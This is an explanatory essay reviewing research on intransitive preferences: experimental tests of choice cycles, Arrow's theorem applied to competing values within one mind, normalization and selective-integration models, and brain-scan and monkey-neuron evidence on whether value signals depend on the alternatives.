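Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives an example in which a person's overall choice rates don't reveal her cycles. Suppose that a third of the time she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Another third of the time she has the reverse cycle, and the rest of the time she ranks the options A, B, C. Overall, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and she chooses B over C and A over C equally often. These rates satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity,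 although she has a cycle two thirds of the time.

The triangle inequality can also fail when a person has no cycles. The second adviser might always rank the places A, B, C, but choose wrongly 10 per cent of the time between A and B or between B and C, and 30 per cent of the time between A and C. This would produce exactly the choices that no mixture of rankings could, because the random preference model doesn't allow for slips.

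Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, allows for both errors and changes of mind. To tell them apart, the experimenter asks each question twice in a short session and assumes that the person's true preferences don't change during the session. If her two answers differ, one must be an error. When she errs with probability e, her answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If they differ 18 per cent of the time, for example, her error rate is 10 per cent.

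The experimenter then looks at whole patterns of answers. With an error rate of 10 per cent, Maria's most common accidental cycle appears 8.1 per cent of the time, but she would give it twice in the same session less than 1 per cent of the time. If someone often gives the same cycle twice in a session, slips are a poor explanation. The model estimates how often the person truly has each of the eight patterns of preference. The person's preferences are transitive if the two cyclic patterns have probability zero. To test this, the experimenter checks whether the model fits significantly worse without them.

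In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) applied this method to the experiment in which Butler and Pogrebna had found that a cycle was the most common pattern for some lotteries. The 100 participants had chosen twice between each pair of lotteries in 11 sets of three. Birnbaum later wrote that about 11 per cent of the true preference patterns were cycles in which people favoured the likelier winner, and about 18 per cent were cycles in the opposite direction. The cycles were statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) replied that these results generally supported the original findings.

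A group experiment can't show whether a few people have cycles consistently or many people have them occasionally. For his 2021 study, Birnbaum therefore took four of the sets that had produced the most cycles and had 24 American undergraduates answer each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 short online sessions. He excluded two students because they seemed to be answering at random.

Of the remaining 22 students, 20 most often had a transitive preference pattern. The typical student preferred the lottery whose prizes varied least. But seven students had significant cycles at least some of the time in at least one set of lotteries. Cycles made up about 14 per cent of all true preference patterns.

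The seven differed a great deal:

- One had the likelier-winner cycle an estimated 95 per cent of the time.
- Another gave that cycle on 110 of 120 occasions for two of the sets, but gave a transitive ranking on 113 of 120 occasions for the other two.
- A third gave varied and often transitive answers at first, then gave the likelier-winner cycle every time in the last eight sessions.
- The other four had the opposite cycle, between 8 and 33 per cent of the time.

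Three of the seven satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly, including the student who changed partway through, because her early and late answers averaged out to choice probabilities that looked transitive. Most of the students also changed their minds gradually, and gave more similar answers in sessions close together. This is another problem for Regenwetter and colleagues' test, which assumes that each answer is independent of the others. Birnbaum argues that their own data violate this assumption. Regenwetter and other researchers disputed his analysis in 2013, and Birnbaum rejected their objections.

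Birnbaum's cycles are also open to doubt. Each student answered 780 questions in less than two hours, for course credit and a small chance of a prize. A student who gives the same answers throughout the last eight sessions may have settled on a rule for getting through the task. Birnbaum acknowledges that his design may have led some students to construct their preferences as they went along. Five students usually chose the safer of two lotteries even when the other paid at least as much for every color of marble and more for some.

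The size of the effect also varied between experiments. Under the true-and-error model, 51 per cent of preference patterns in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment with lotteries X, Y and Z were the reverse of the likelier-winner cycle. Birnbaum used the same numbers in dollars and found that reverse cycle in only 2 per cent. He recruited from a different population and presented the lotteries in a table showing what each paid for each color of marble, a format Butler and Pogrebna had avoided. Either difference might explain the gap, but a cycle whose frequency varies this much between experiments is not a stable feature of how people value those lotteries.

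### Returning to Tversky's gambles

Ranyard and colleagues fitted their additive-difference model to data from 129 participants in Tversky's original experiment and six replications. According to Birnbaum, the model fitted about 85 per cent of them acceptably, and about 30 per cent seemed to violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model allows. Birnbaum objected that some of these people might have had transitive rankings that changed, as the adviser did.

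In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) partly answered this question by testing the triangle inequality as well as weak stochastic transitivity. They refitted the data from Tversky's experiment and four of the replications, which had 116 participants in total, but data survive for only 90. Using current statistical methods, they found that three of Tversky's eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky had reported five, and Iverson and Falmagne had found one. Two of the three also violated the triangle inequality.

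Ranyard and colleagues then compared, for each person, models that allow cycles with models that don't. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another, with a penalty for models flexible enough to fit almost anything. For 26 of the 90 people, the best-supported model violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. For another 15, it violated only weak stochastic transitivity. Those 15 could have had rankings that changed, so the 26 are better evidence of cycles.

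Seven of the 26 came from the two experiments that had selected people who seemed likely to have cycles. The other 19 were about a quarter of the 77 participants in the three experiments that had not selected participants this way. The proportion varied from none of the 18 students Regenwetter and colleagues tested to 11 of the 30 people in a brain-imaging experiment.

If the violations came only from slips, it should be hard to predict who will have them. Ranyard and colleagues used people's other choices to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity in four of the experiments. Models with such violations fitted best for 19 of the 29 people predicted to violate it, but for only four of the 31 predicted not to. This is good evidence that the violations didn't come only from slips, but it isn't evidence against changing rankings, because someone whose rankings shift as the adviser's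 do would violate weak stochastic transitivity in both sets of choices.

The refits also bear on how people come to have cycles. A model in which people weigh differences gradually was the better description for about 20 per cent of all participants, while one with a threshold, like the lexicographic semiorder that Tversky had in mind, was better for only two people. Birnbaum doubts both explanations, which assume that people compare gambles attribute by attribute. If they do, an attribute that is the same in both gambles should not affect their choice. Suppose one gamble pays $95 or $5, another pays $55 or $20, and both have the same chance of paying the larger amount. A person who compares attributes separately should choose the same gamble whether that chance is 95 or 10 per cent. In two experiments with more than 1,500 participants in total, Birnbaum and his co-authors found that people's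 choices strongly violated this condition. Very few people had systematic cycles, and even those few violated it.

Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used evidence from how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster when they like one option much more than the other, so response times can help to distinguish a real preference from noise. They applied their method to two existing data sets and concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity reflected real cycles in people's preferences, which no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could explain. One of the data sets came from the same brain-imaging experiment that Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed, so the two results are not independent. The result is also stronger evidence against the view that people have a fixed ranking and sometimes make mistakes than against the view that their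 ranking changes.

### How common are true cycles?

Evidence since 2011 strongly suggests that some people have true cycles. Birnbaum's most consistent participants gave the same cycle dozens of times, which neither occasional slips nor a changing transitive ranking would produce. But even when researchers choose options to produce cycles, most people's preferences are transitive most of the time. A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a third of people have a cycle at least occasionally over the sets of gambles that are best at producing them, and that only a few have one consistently. The large experiments by Birnbaum and his co-authors suggest that the true figure could be lower.

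Cycles depend on how far apart the options are. Tversky gave 36 other students the short test he had used to select participants, and 13 of them showed the cyclic pattern with his original gambles. When he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, six did. When he instead reduced the difference between neighbouring prizes from 25 cents to 10, eight did.

Cycles may also be more likely when people don't know how to judge the options. In 2015 Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie had people choose between options with unfamiliar attributes or missing information. They expected each option to look different depending on what it was compared with. Birnbaum reports that five of the 22 participants in one of their experiments had the predicted cycle, and that an analysis using the true-and-error model confirmed this.

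Cycles are probably rarer among everyday choices than among these gambles, but no experiment described here measured how much rarer. The experimenters looked for options that were close in overall value and involved awkward trade-offs, while many everyday choices include an option that is clearly better.

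## Do voting paradoxes apply to a brain that weighs several values?

The forum commenter who suggested "transativization" thought that voting paradoxes probably don't apply to brains, because neural signals, unlike votes, vary in strength. He is right about a brain that gives each option a total on a single scale and picks the higher one. But some other ways of combining these signals produce preference cycles, and at least one of those ways may help a brain choose well.

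### Arrow's theorem inside one head

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that Condorcet's paradox isn't a peculiarity of majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns several rankings into one overall set of preferences. To apply it to Maria, replace the voters with attributes, or with submodules of her brain, each of which ranks the options. Arrow's conditions then become:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every combination of rankings.
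- Unanimity: if every attribute favours A over B, Maria prefers A to B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: her preference between A and B depends only on how each attribute ranks A against B, and not on where any attribute ranks C.
- Non-dictatorship: no single attribute always gets its way.
- Transitivity: her overall preferences are always transitive.

If there are at least two attributes and three options, no rule meets all five conditions. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) state the theorem in terms of cycles, which suits a question about brains. Any rule that meets all the conditions except transitivity produces a cycle for some combination of rankings. They also prove that some combination produces a cycle through every option. If Maria's preferences cycle among only three dishes, she might still prefer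 a pizza to all of them, but if they cycle through the whole menu, there is always another dish she prefers to the one she picks.

The proof uses Condorcet's table. Suppose Maria's rule meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship. Call a set of attributes decisive if she prefers one option to another whenever all the attributes in the set favour it. By unanimity, the set of all her attributes is decisive. Now split any decisive set into two parts, S and T, and suppose that the rankings are as follows:

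| Attributes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A | B | C |
| T | C | A | B |
| All others | B | C | A |

S and T both favour A over B, so Maria prefers A to B. Since her preferences are transitive, she must also prefer either A to C or C to B. Only S favours A over C, and only T favours C over B. So one of the two parts determines her preference between a pair of options, even though every attribute outside it favours the other option.

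Suppose it is S, whose ranking of A above C prevails. Now change the rankings so that S ranks A first, C second and B third, while every other attribute ranks C above both A and B. Maria prefers A to C because S ranks A higher, and she prefers C to B because every attribute ranks C higher, so by transitivity she prefers A to B. This holds however the other attributes rank A against B, so S alone can put A above B. Similar steps show that S is decisive for every pair. S can then be split in the same way, and the splitting can continue until a single attribute is decisive, which makes that attribute a dictator.

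A dictator in a mind is a single attribute that decides every choice, which is less objectionable than a dictator in a state. Someone who always buys the cheapest petrol chooses by price alone, and her preferences are transitive. But a person who lets several attributes matter has to give up another of Arrow's conditions.

The submodules' rankings might never conflict in a way that produces a cycle. Suppose Maria's submodules differ only about how large a lunch she should eat. Each has an ideal size and ranks other lunches lower the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting over such rankings produces no cycles, at least when the number of voters is odd.

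Another possibility is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maria could give each option two points for every attribute on which it comes first and one point for every attribute on which it comes second. With Condorcet's rankings, all three options get three points, so she is indifferent between them. But this only works while she has all three in mind. If she sees them two at a time, the option that comes first on more attributes gets more points, so her choices form a cycle.

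Arrow's theorem also covers rules that look nothing like voting. Take the dieter from the forum, who prefers celery to starving, starving to a hot fudge sundae, and the sundae to celery. She might have only two submodules. One ranks options by health, with celery first, starving second and the sundae third. The other ranks them by taste, with the sundae first, celery second and starving third. If her choices follow the health ranking whenever starving is an option, and the taste ranking when both options are foods, she has exactly this cycle. Giving each submodule one vote would not produce it, because they would tie whenever they disagreed.

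In *Efficiently irrational*, a review of research on choice and the brain, Glimcher (2022) calls this type of explanation "multiple selves". On this account, each self is consistent on its own, and switching between selves causes the inconsistency. Glimcher says this was the standard explanation of intransitive choices until recently, but he rejects it.

### Why strength of preference isn't enough

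Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so a rule that uses the strength of preferences can avoid its conclusion. For example, the three submodules with scores out of ten have the same rankings as in Condorcet's paradox, but adding up their scores puts B first.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that knowing how strongly voters prefer each option doesn't help if their units can't be compared. Suppose a submodule scores A at 10 and B at 9, on a scale with no fixed zero or unit. Multiplying its scores by 1,000 and subtracting 9,000 gives 1,000 for A and 0 for B, which represents the same preferences just as well. So for any two options, the scores show only which one the submodule prefers. If Maria's preference between A and B also can't depend on C, her rule can use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

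Those totals assume that a point is worth the same from every submodule. If a point from the third submodule were worth ten from either of the others, C would have 102, A 40 and B 19. Either set of weights gives a transitive order, but the scores alone don't determine which set to use.

When the voters are different people, it is hard to say what would make one exchange rate correct, but within a brain the rate depends partly on wiring. If signals about taste and health reach the same group of neurons, each has some effect on them, and the relative sizes of the effects are the exchange rate. This rate exists even if it is a bad one, in the sense that Maria would regret her choices.

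Voting paradoxes bear on the brain differently depending on whether its value signals are on a single scale where it combines them, which neuroscientists call a common currency. Counting action potentials per second, as lukeprog proposed, isn't enough to find such a scale, because a neuron that fires 20 times a second through strong connections can have more effect than one that fires 40 times a second through weak ones. Researchers need recordings and studies of brain injury to find out whether the brain has a common currency.

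### What addition needs

Suppose that Maria's brain does have a common currency. For each option x, it multiplies the value of every attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x).

It then picks the option with the higher total. The totals are a utility function, so her preferences are transitive.

So the commenter's argument requires three things of the brain. It must have a common currency, with an exchange rate that doesn't depend on which options it is comparing. The value it gives an option must not depend on the rival option. And it must add up the values before it compares the options.

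The dieter's cycle could return if the exchange rate varied, for example if taste counted for more whenever both options were food. An exchange rate that changed only from day to day would cause less trouble, because she would still have a transitive ranking at every moment, as in a random preference model.

Comparing options within each submodule before adding across submodules can lose the cardinal information. Suppose each of the three submodules scores the options but outputs only which one scored higher. A submodule that scores A at 10 and B at 9 then counts as much as one that scores B at 10 and A at 0. This amounts to majority voting and produces a cycle here, even though every submodule represents its values cardinally. By Tversky's theorem on the additive-difference model, comparing before adding guarantees transitive preferences with three or more submodules only if each submodule's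 output is strictly proportional to the difference between its scores.

The forum sceptic's remark that a synapse either fires or doesn't is therefore relevant, but it doesn't settle the question. A neuron can signal a large difference by firing more often, so all-or-nothing signals can add up to a graded one.

*Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* points out that we can't expect a brain to meet all three conditions just because that would make it convenient to describe with a utility function.

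### Scaling each value by its rival

Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so they have trouble representing absolute values. If a neuron had to cover everything from one dollar to two million on a fixed scale, it would respond almost identically to one dollar and two dollars. Sensory systems in many species handle this through divisive normalization, in which the response to one input is divided by the combined strength of several. It is easier to tell a 1-gram rock from a 2-gram rock than a 101-gram rock from a 102-gram one, and normalization produces the same pattern.

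Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, propose that the brain treats the attributes of options in this way. When Maria compares x with y, her brain replaces x's value on each attribute, xₙ, with

xₙ / (xₙ + yₙ),

and then adds up the results for x. It does the same for y. On each attribute, x's advantage over y is therefore

(xₙ − yₙ) / (xₙ + yₙ).

This model has a common currency, and the signals are fully cardinal. But x's value now depends on y.

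Consider three options whose values add up to 6:

| Option | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If Maria added up the values, she would be indifferent between all three. With pairwise normalization, A's advantage over B is

−1/3 − 1/5 + 2/4 = −1/30,

so she prefers B. The other comparisons involve the same fractions in a different order, so she also prefers C to B and A to C, each by 1/30. Her preferences run in a circle.

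The cycles come from normalizing the attributes before adding them up. If her brain added first and then divided each total by the sum of both totals, the higher total would still be higher, so normalization by itself doesn't cause cycles.

In the example, Maria always prefers the option that is ahead on two of the three attributes. Landry and Webb claim that whenever each option is best on one attribute, second on another and worst on the third, their model allows only cycles in this direction. To check the claim, take one attribute and call its values h, m and l, from highest to lowest. Going round the circle in the majority's direction, this attribute counts in favour twice, when h meets m and when m meets l, and against once, when l meets h. Its total contribution is

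(h − m)/(h + m) + (m − l)/(m + l) − (h − l)/(h + l) = (h − m)(m − l)(h − l) / [(h + m)(m + l)(h + l)],

which is always positive. The three margins round the circle must therefore have a positive sum. A cycle in the other direction would need all three to be negative, so it is impossible, and the claim is correct.

Landry and Webb also show that their model allows no cycles when there are only two attributes. Maria then prefers x to y exactly when x₁x₂ is greater than y₁y₂, so each option has a fixed score, the product of its two values. On each attribute, the advantage (x − y)/(x + y) depends only on the ratio of the two options' values, and so only on the difference between their logarithms. Pairwise normalization is therefore an additive-difference model that applies the same curved function to every attribute. By Tversky's theorem, such a model can produce cycles with three attributes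 but not with two.

The model therefore can't explain the best-known cycles in the literature. Tversky's gambles differed in two attributes, the chance of winning and the prize, whose product is the average winnings. Anyone who chose by pairwise normalization would rank those gambles from e down to a, with no cycle.

The cycles the model predicts are also fragile. If A's third value rises from 3 to 3.3, Maria prefers A to both of the others, and the cycle disappears. Neuroscientists often add a constant σ to the denominator, making x's normalized value x/(σ + x + y). Landry and Webb prove that any cycles still run in the majority's direction, but the larger the constant, the closer the model comes to plain addition. In the example, the margin falls from 1/30 to 1/60 when σ = 1, and to less than a thousandth when σ = 10.

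As evidence, Landry and Webb cite May's experiment on marriage partners, in which 17 of 62 people gave the majority-rule cycle and nobody gave its reverse. They also asked 173 University of Toronto students to choose between pairs of Niagara Falls holiday packages that differed in dining, touring and lodging. One student received a package he or she had chosen. Seventeen students had a cycle, and 13 of those cycles ran in the majority's direction, a significant imbalance.

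But slips could produce a similar imbalance. Suppose all 173 students had the same transitive ranking, which agreed with the majority-rule cycle in two of three comparisons, and each gave the wrong answer one time in ten. About 14 would give the majority-rule cycle, and one or two would give its reverse. Students' rankings presumably vary more than this, so slips may not explain the whole imbalance, but the experiment doesn't rule them out.

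Other experiments have found cycles in the opposite direction. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment with lotteries X, Y and Z, the most common pattern was the reverse of the likelier-winner cycle. That pattern would have been impossible if people had compared the lotteries outcome by outcome, normalizing the prizes in pounds and weighting each result by its probability.

The model has better support as an account of how a third option affects a choice. In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb applied it to a standard choice experiment and to one with decoys, which are options added to make another option look better. In both, it captured the variation in people's behaviour better than a model that adds up unnormalized values. This is evidence that values depend on the alternatives, which makes cycles possible, but not that cycles occur.

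Even in an animal with a simple brain, options can affect each other's values. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces violations of transitivity in a small worm to single sensory neurons, in which one option changes the response to another. If that is right, the worm's preference cycles arise before there are separate evaluations that could be combined like votes.

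### Damping the weaker signal

An option's value also depends on its rival if the brain gives less weight to whichever option is worse on the attribute it is considering. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, call this selective integration. The brain considers one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each option. On each attribute, it adds the higher value in full but multiplies the lower one by 1 − w before adding it, where w is between 0 and 1. When w is 0, the brain adds all the values in full.

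Suppose Maria compares A = (1, 2, 3) with B = (2, 3, 1), and w is 1/2. A is behind on the first two attributes, so its total is 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5. B is behind only on the third, so its total is 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5. She prefers B to A, and by the same reasoning C to B and A to C. This is the same cycle that pairwise normalization produces, but with a much larger margin. For any w, the margin is 2w, so even slight damping produces a cycle when the plain totals are equal.

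To test the model, Tsetsos and colleagues showed people two streams of bars side by side, asked which stream was taller on average, and offered a bonus for accuracy. In their main experiment, 28 people saw nine pairs of bars on each trial, at 400 milliseconds a pair. On some trials the two streams had the same average height, but one had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. These trials came from sets of three streams in which A beat B in most pairs, B beat C, and C beat A.

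People chose the stream that won more pairs 61 to 63 per cent of the time, and the tendency was significant in 17 of the 28 people. They were also more likely to choose a stream when the experimenters made all its bars slightly taller without changing its number of wins, so they weren't just counting wins.

Pairwise normalization could also explain a preference for the frequent winner, but its predictions differ from those of selective integration when one stream has bars of height 1 and 5 and another has two bars of height 3. The streams have the same average and each wins one pair, so counting wins gives a tie. With w = 1/2, selective integration favours the uneven stream, which scores 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 against 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 for the even one. Pairwise normalization favours the even stream, since 3 × 3 is more than 1 × 5. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people favoured the more variable stream.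 Participants' accuracy was 23 percentage points higher when the taller stream was the more variable one than when it was the less variable one.

Two further experiments tested whether people discarded information because they had too little time or saw too few pairs. In one, 17 people saw the bars at a slower rate of one pair a second, and their preference for frequent winners was much the same. It should have weakened if they had been discarding information to keep up. In the other, 27 people saw either six or 12 pairs, and the preference was stronger with 12. It should have been stronger with six if people had been using a rough rule because they had little information.

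These experiments didn't test properly for cycles, because people saw each comparison within a set of three only once. A fourth experiment, which did test for them properly, presented the streams as job candidates and used coloured frames to show which bars stood for intelligence, motivation and experience. Each of the 21 participants saw the same three candidates many times, two at a time. Eleven participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, but only three violated the triangle inequality.

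The other eight could therefore have had a ranking that changed from trial to trial. Someone who looked at only one of the three qualities on each trial, picked at random, would choose the frequent winner two thirds of the time, as the adviser did with her three meeting places. Tsetsos and colleagues reply that the triangle inequality is so strict a test that it would miss real cycles of moderate size, and that the violations they found are very unlikely to be spurious. Participants were also right on 85 to 98 per cent of the ordinary trials, which counts against the changing-ranking explanation because this would be hard for someone who ignored two thirds of the information.

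Even so, the participants were judging heights, not saying what they wanted. They were supposed to weigh the three qualities equally, and the options in the cycles were exactly tied. The experiment is good evidence that people combine graded signals in a way that produces cycles, but weaker evidence that cyclic preferences about jobs or holidays arise this way.

### Why damping can improve choices

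Discarding part of the evidence would be wasteful if the brain could add up values perfectly, but neurons are noisy. Some of the noise affects the brain's perception of each value. The rest, which Tsetsos and colleagues call late noise, affects the running totals.

Suppose X = (6, 5, 3) and Y = (4, 3, 5). X is better by 14 to 12, but late noise can easily reverse a gap of 2. With w = 1/2, the totals are 12.5 for X and 8.5 for Y, so the gap grows to 4 and the same amount of noise is less likely to reverse it.

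Damping can also make the brain choose the worse option. If X = (7, 2, 4) and Y = (2, 5, 5), X is better by 13 to 12, but damping gives Y 11 and X 10, because Y wins two of the three comparisons. The same bias towards the option that wins more comparisons produces the cycles. But the better option usually does win more comparisons, so more often than not damping widens the gap in its favour.

Tsetsos and colleagues simulated many choices of this kind. Without late noise, the most accurate policy was to add up everything in full. With late noise, the best value of w was above zero, and it rose as the noise increased. Noise in perception lowered the best value, because it makes the winner of each comparison less informative.

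They then estimated late noise and damping for each of the 93 people in the four experiments. People with more late noise damped the weaker signal more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. Since both estimates came from fitting one model to the same choices, the fitting method could have created the correlation. To check, the researchers simulated people whose noise and damping were unrelated, fitted the model to the simulated choices, and found no correlation.

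The benefit depends on a limit to how strongly neurons can respond. A brain that could amplify both signals without limit would make the late noise negligible without discarding anything. Tsetsos and colleagues assume that this would take too much energy. If they are right, a brain that damps weaker signals gets more reward overall than one that adds everything up, and occasional cycles are a side effect. The cycles bring no benefit, but they did no harm in the experiments because the options were equally good.

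Glimcher argues more broadly that representing values more precisely would make a person's choices more consistent but use more energy. At some point, removing another inconsistency would take more energy than it is worth. On this view, an efficient brain will make some intransitive choices even if it has a single common currency and no competing selves.

### Conflict in a well-designed brain

The sceptic on the forum started from a brain made of submodules that disagree. Such disagreement can be part of a good design, even though all the parts of an animal share the same interest in its survival and reproduction. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, show mathematically that when a decision-making system has natural physiological limits, the best possible version of it can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even if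 the whole system has a single purpose. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) models populations in which agents whose minds consist of modules in a hierarchy multiply faster than agents with unitary minds, and evolution leads to internal conflict.

These results make the sceptic's picture of the brain more plausible. They also mean that Maria could feel torn between celery and a sundae without her brain being badly designed. But they don't show that human brains contain conflicting agents. Glimcher thinks human brains don't, because researchers who looked for competing modules kept finding a single representation of value.

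Conflict doesn't imply cycles either. Livnat and Pippenger proved that the best system can contain conflict, not that its choices will be intransitive. The three submodules with scores out of ten disagree about every pair of options, but their total scores still give a transitive order. Cycles can also occur without conflict, since a person judging the heights of bars has only one aim and can still make intransitive judgments.

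## What do brain recordings and brain injuries show?

Choices can form cycles if the value the brain gives an option depends on what the option is compared with. Neuroscientists have investigated whether brains work this way by scanning people as they choose, recording from neurons in animals, and testing patients with brain damage.

### Scanning people whose choices form cycles

In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2010), Kalenscher, Tobler and colleagues adapted Tversky's gambles for a brain scanner. Their five gambles ran from a 29 per cent chance of $500 to a 41 per cent chance of $400, in steps of $25 and 3 percentage points. The dollars were play money, worth one euro cent each. Participants saw each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with control choices in which the gambles differed only in the prize or only in the chance of winning. The researchers scanned 31 people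 and excluded four who moved their heads too much.

They classed 17 of the remaining 27 people as intransitive, using an index of how much a person's choices would have to change to remove every cycle. These 17 tended to take the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were further apart, as Tversky's students had. But in the control choices, everyone consistently picked the better gamble, even when the chances differed by only 3 percentage points. So the cycles arose because people gave small differences in probability little weight when the prizes also differed, not because they couldn't see those differences.

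The researchers then looked for brain areas whose activity varied with each gamble's desirability relative to its rival, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing it. If Maria chooses gamble a over b 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so a scores about 1.4 against b. If she chooses a over e only 20 per cent of the time, a scores about −1.4 against e.

In the 17 intransitive people, activity rose with the chosen gamble's score in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the putamen, part of the striatum deep in the brain. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell as the score rose, although earlier studies had repeatedly found that activity there rises with value. The researchers then compared activity when people chose each gamble in sets of three. The areas where activity rose with the score were more active for the first gamble than for the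 second, and for the second than for the third, but less active for the first than for the third. Kalenscher and colleagues concluded that the brain's value signals were themselves intransitive.

Kalenscher and colleagues selected these areas because the areas' activity followed a score that was already cyclic in these people. Any area that follows such a score will show a cycle, as they acknowledge, so finding one there is not independent evidence that the brain stores cyclic values. If a person's choices form a cycle, some part of her brain must reflect this, at the latest when it moves her finger to the button. The score also measures how strongly she favours the gamble she picked, so an area that registered how easy the decision was could follow it without helping to value the gambles.

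Even a single brain area can carry distinct signals for value and for the decision. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) recorded from single neurons while monkeys weighed benefits against drawbacks, and found separate patterns of activity for value and for choice (*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*). A scan that averages over many thousands of neurons could easily mix the two.

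Kalenscher and colleagues also used a lenient statistical threshold. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and they accepted a voxel if its result had less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance, without correcting for the number of voxels they tested. With 50,000 voxels, about 50 would pass by chance. They required at least five neighbouring voxels to pass together, which removes many false results, but they had also smoothed the images, which makes false results more likely to cluster.

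The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to the prize and to the chance of winning for each pair of gambles. Activity in the right insula was highest for neighbouring gambles, where the prize mattered most. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex increased as the gambles moved further apart and the chance of winning became more important. Neither area responded to the size of the differences in the control choices, where there was nothing to trade off. These results fit an additive-difference model of how the cycles arise, but the researchers estimated the weights from the same choices they were trying to explain, and used the same lenient threshold.

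### How many of them had cycles?

In a commentary on this experiment, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argued that the index was not a sound way to identify people with cyclic preferences, because it didn't come from any model of how people choose. They reanalysed the choices of 30 participants with Bayes factors, comparing several models with one that put no constraints on a person's choice probabilities:

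| Best-supported model | People |
|---|---|
| Random preference model with transitive rankings | 6 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 8 |
| Varying lexicographic semiorders, which allow cycles | 4 |
| No constraints, which allows cycles | 3 |
| No clear winner | 9 |

Transitive models best fitted the choices of 14 people, models that allow cycles best fitted those of seven, and the results were inconclusive for the other nine. The original index classed 18 of the same 30 people as intransitive. Kalenscher and colleagues reported 17 of 27, but the two papers counted different sets of people. At least three of Brown and colleagues' 30 must have been among the four people whose scans were unusable because of head movement, which doesn't affect the record of their choices.

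The best evidence of cycles comes from eight of the 30 people, for whom both transitive models did clearly worse than the model without constraints. Ranyard and colleagues later found 11. The eight include all but one of the seven. That person also fitted the random preference model well, so their choices could have come from changing transitive rankings. The other two were among the nine undecided people, and for them both transitive models did at least 500 times worse than the model without constraints.

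This matters for the scans because the researchers averaged brain activity over all 17 people they had classed as intransitive. Of the 18 people the index flagged in the reanalysis, three best fitted the random preference model, and the results for nine were inconclusive. Brown and colleagues recommended analysing only the scans of people whose choices clearly fitted one model, although this might require more participants.

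They also recommended looking for differences in brain activity between people who change their minds and people who make slips. The original analysis assumed that someone who picked a gamble she usually rejected had made a slip, so her brain would still register the gamble's usual low value. If she had changed her mind, her brain would register a high value for it at that moment.

### Values that don't depend on the menu

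The best evidence that brains use fixed values comes from monkeys. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between two juices in varying amounts, and the researchers work out an exchange rate from its choices. In one session, a monkey treated a drop of its preferred juice as worth 4.1 drops of the other. Some neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, signal the value of one of the juices on offer. Others signal which juice the monkey chooses, or the value of that juice.

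These neurons respond to more than taste. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons there respond less to an odour after the animal has drunk its fill of the juice that goes with it.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that these value signals do not change with the other options offered. Harvard University's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the finding with the example of a restaurant menu, where the neurons respond the same way to steak whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. If a diner's choices depend only on these signals, her preferences can't form a cycle.

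This argument works only if the signals affect what the animal chooses. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis reports, based on electrical stimulation, that they do. The orbitofrontal cortex also seems to help compare the values it represents, as Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*.

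Some other signals do depend on the alternatives. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (Yamada, Louie and colleagues, 2018) reports that the brain scales values, as in models of normalization. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports that when monkeys saw two options in turn, many neurons signalled the difference in value once the second appeared. This difference signal is not evidence of cycles, because a brain with fixed values also has to compare them.

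Results can depend on when researchers measure brain activity. The superior colliculus is a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. According to *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus*, its first responses to an option depended on which other options were available. Once the researchers sorted its later responses by the option's value and the animal's choice, those responses did not depend on the other options.

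The results from monkeys don't directly contradict those of Kalenscher and colleagues. Juices differ in kind and amount, and a monkey can learn what each is worth by drinking it. People choosing between the gambles have to make awkward trade-offs. A brain could use fixed values for familiar goods but compare such gambles attribute by attribute.

### Adapting to the range of values

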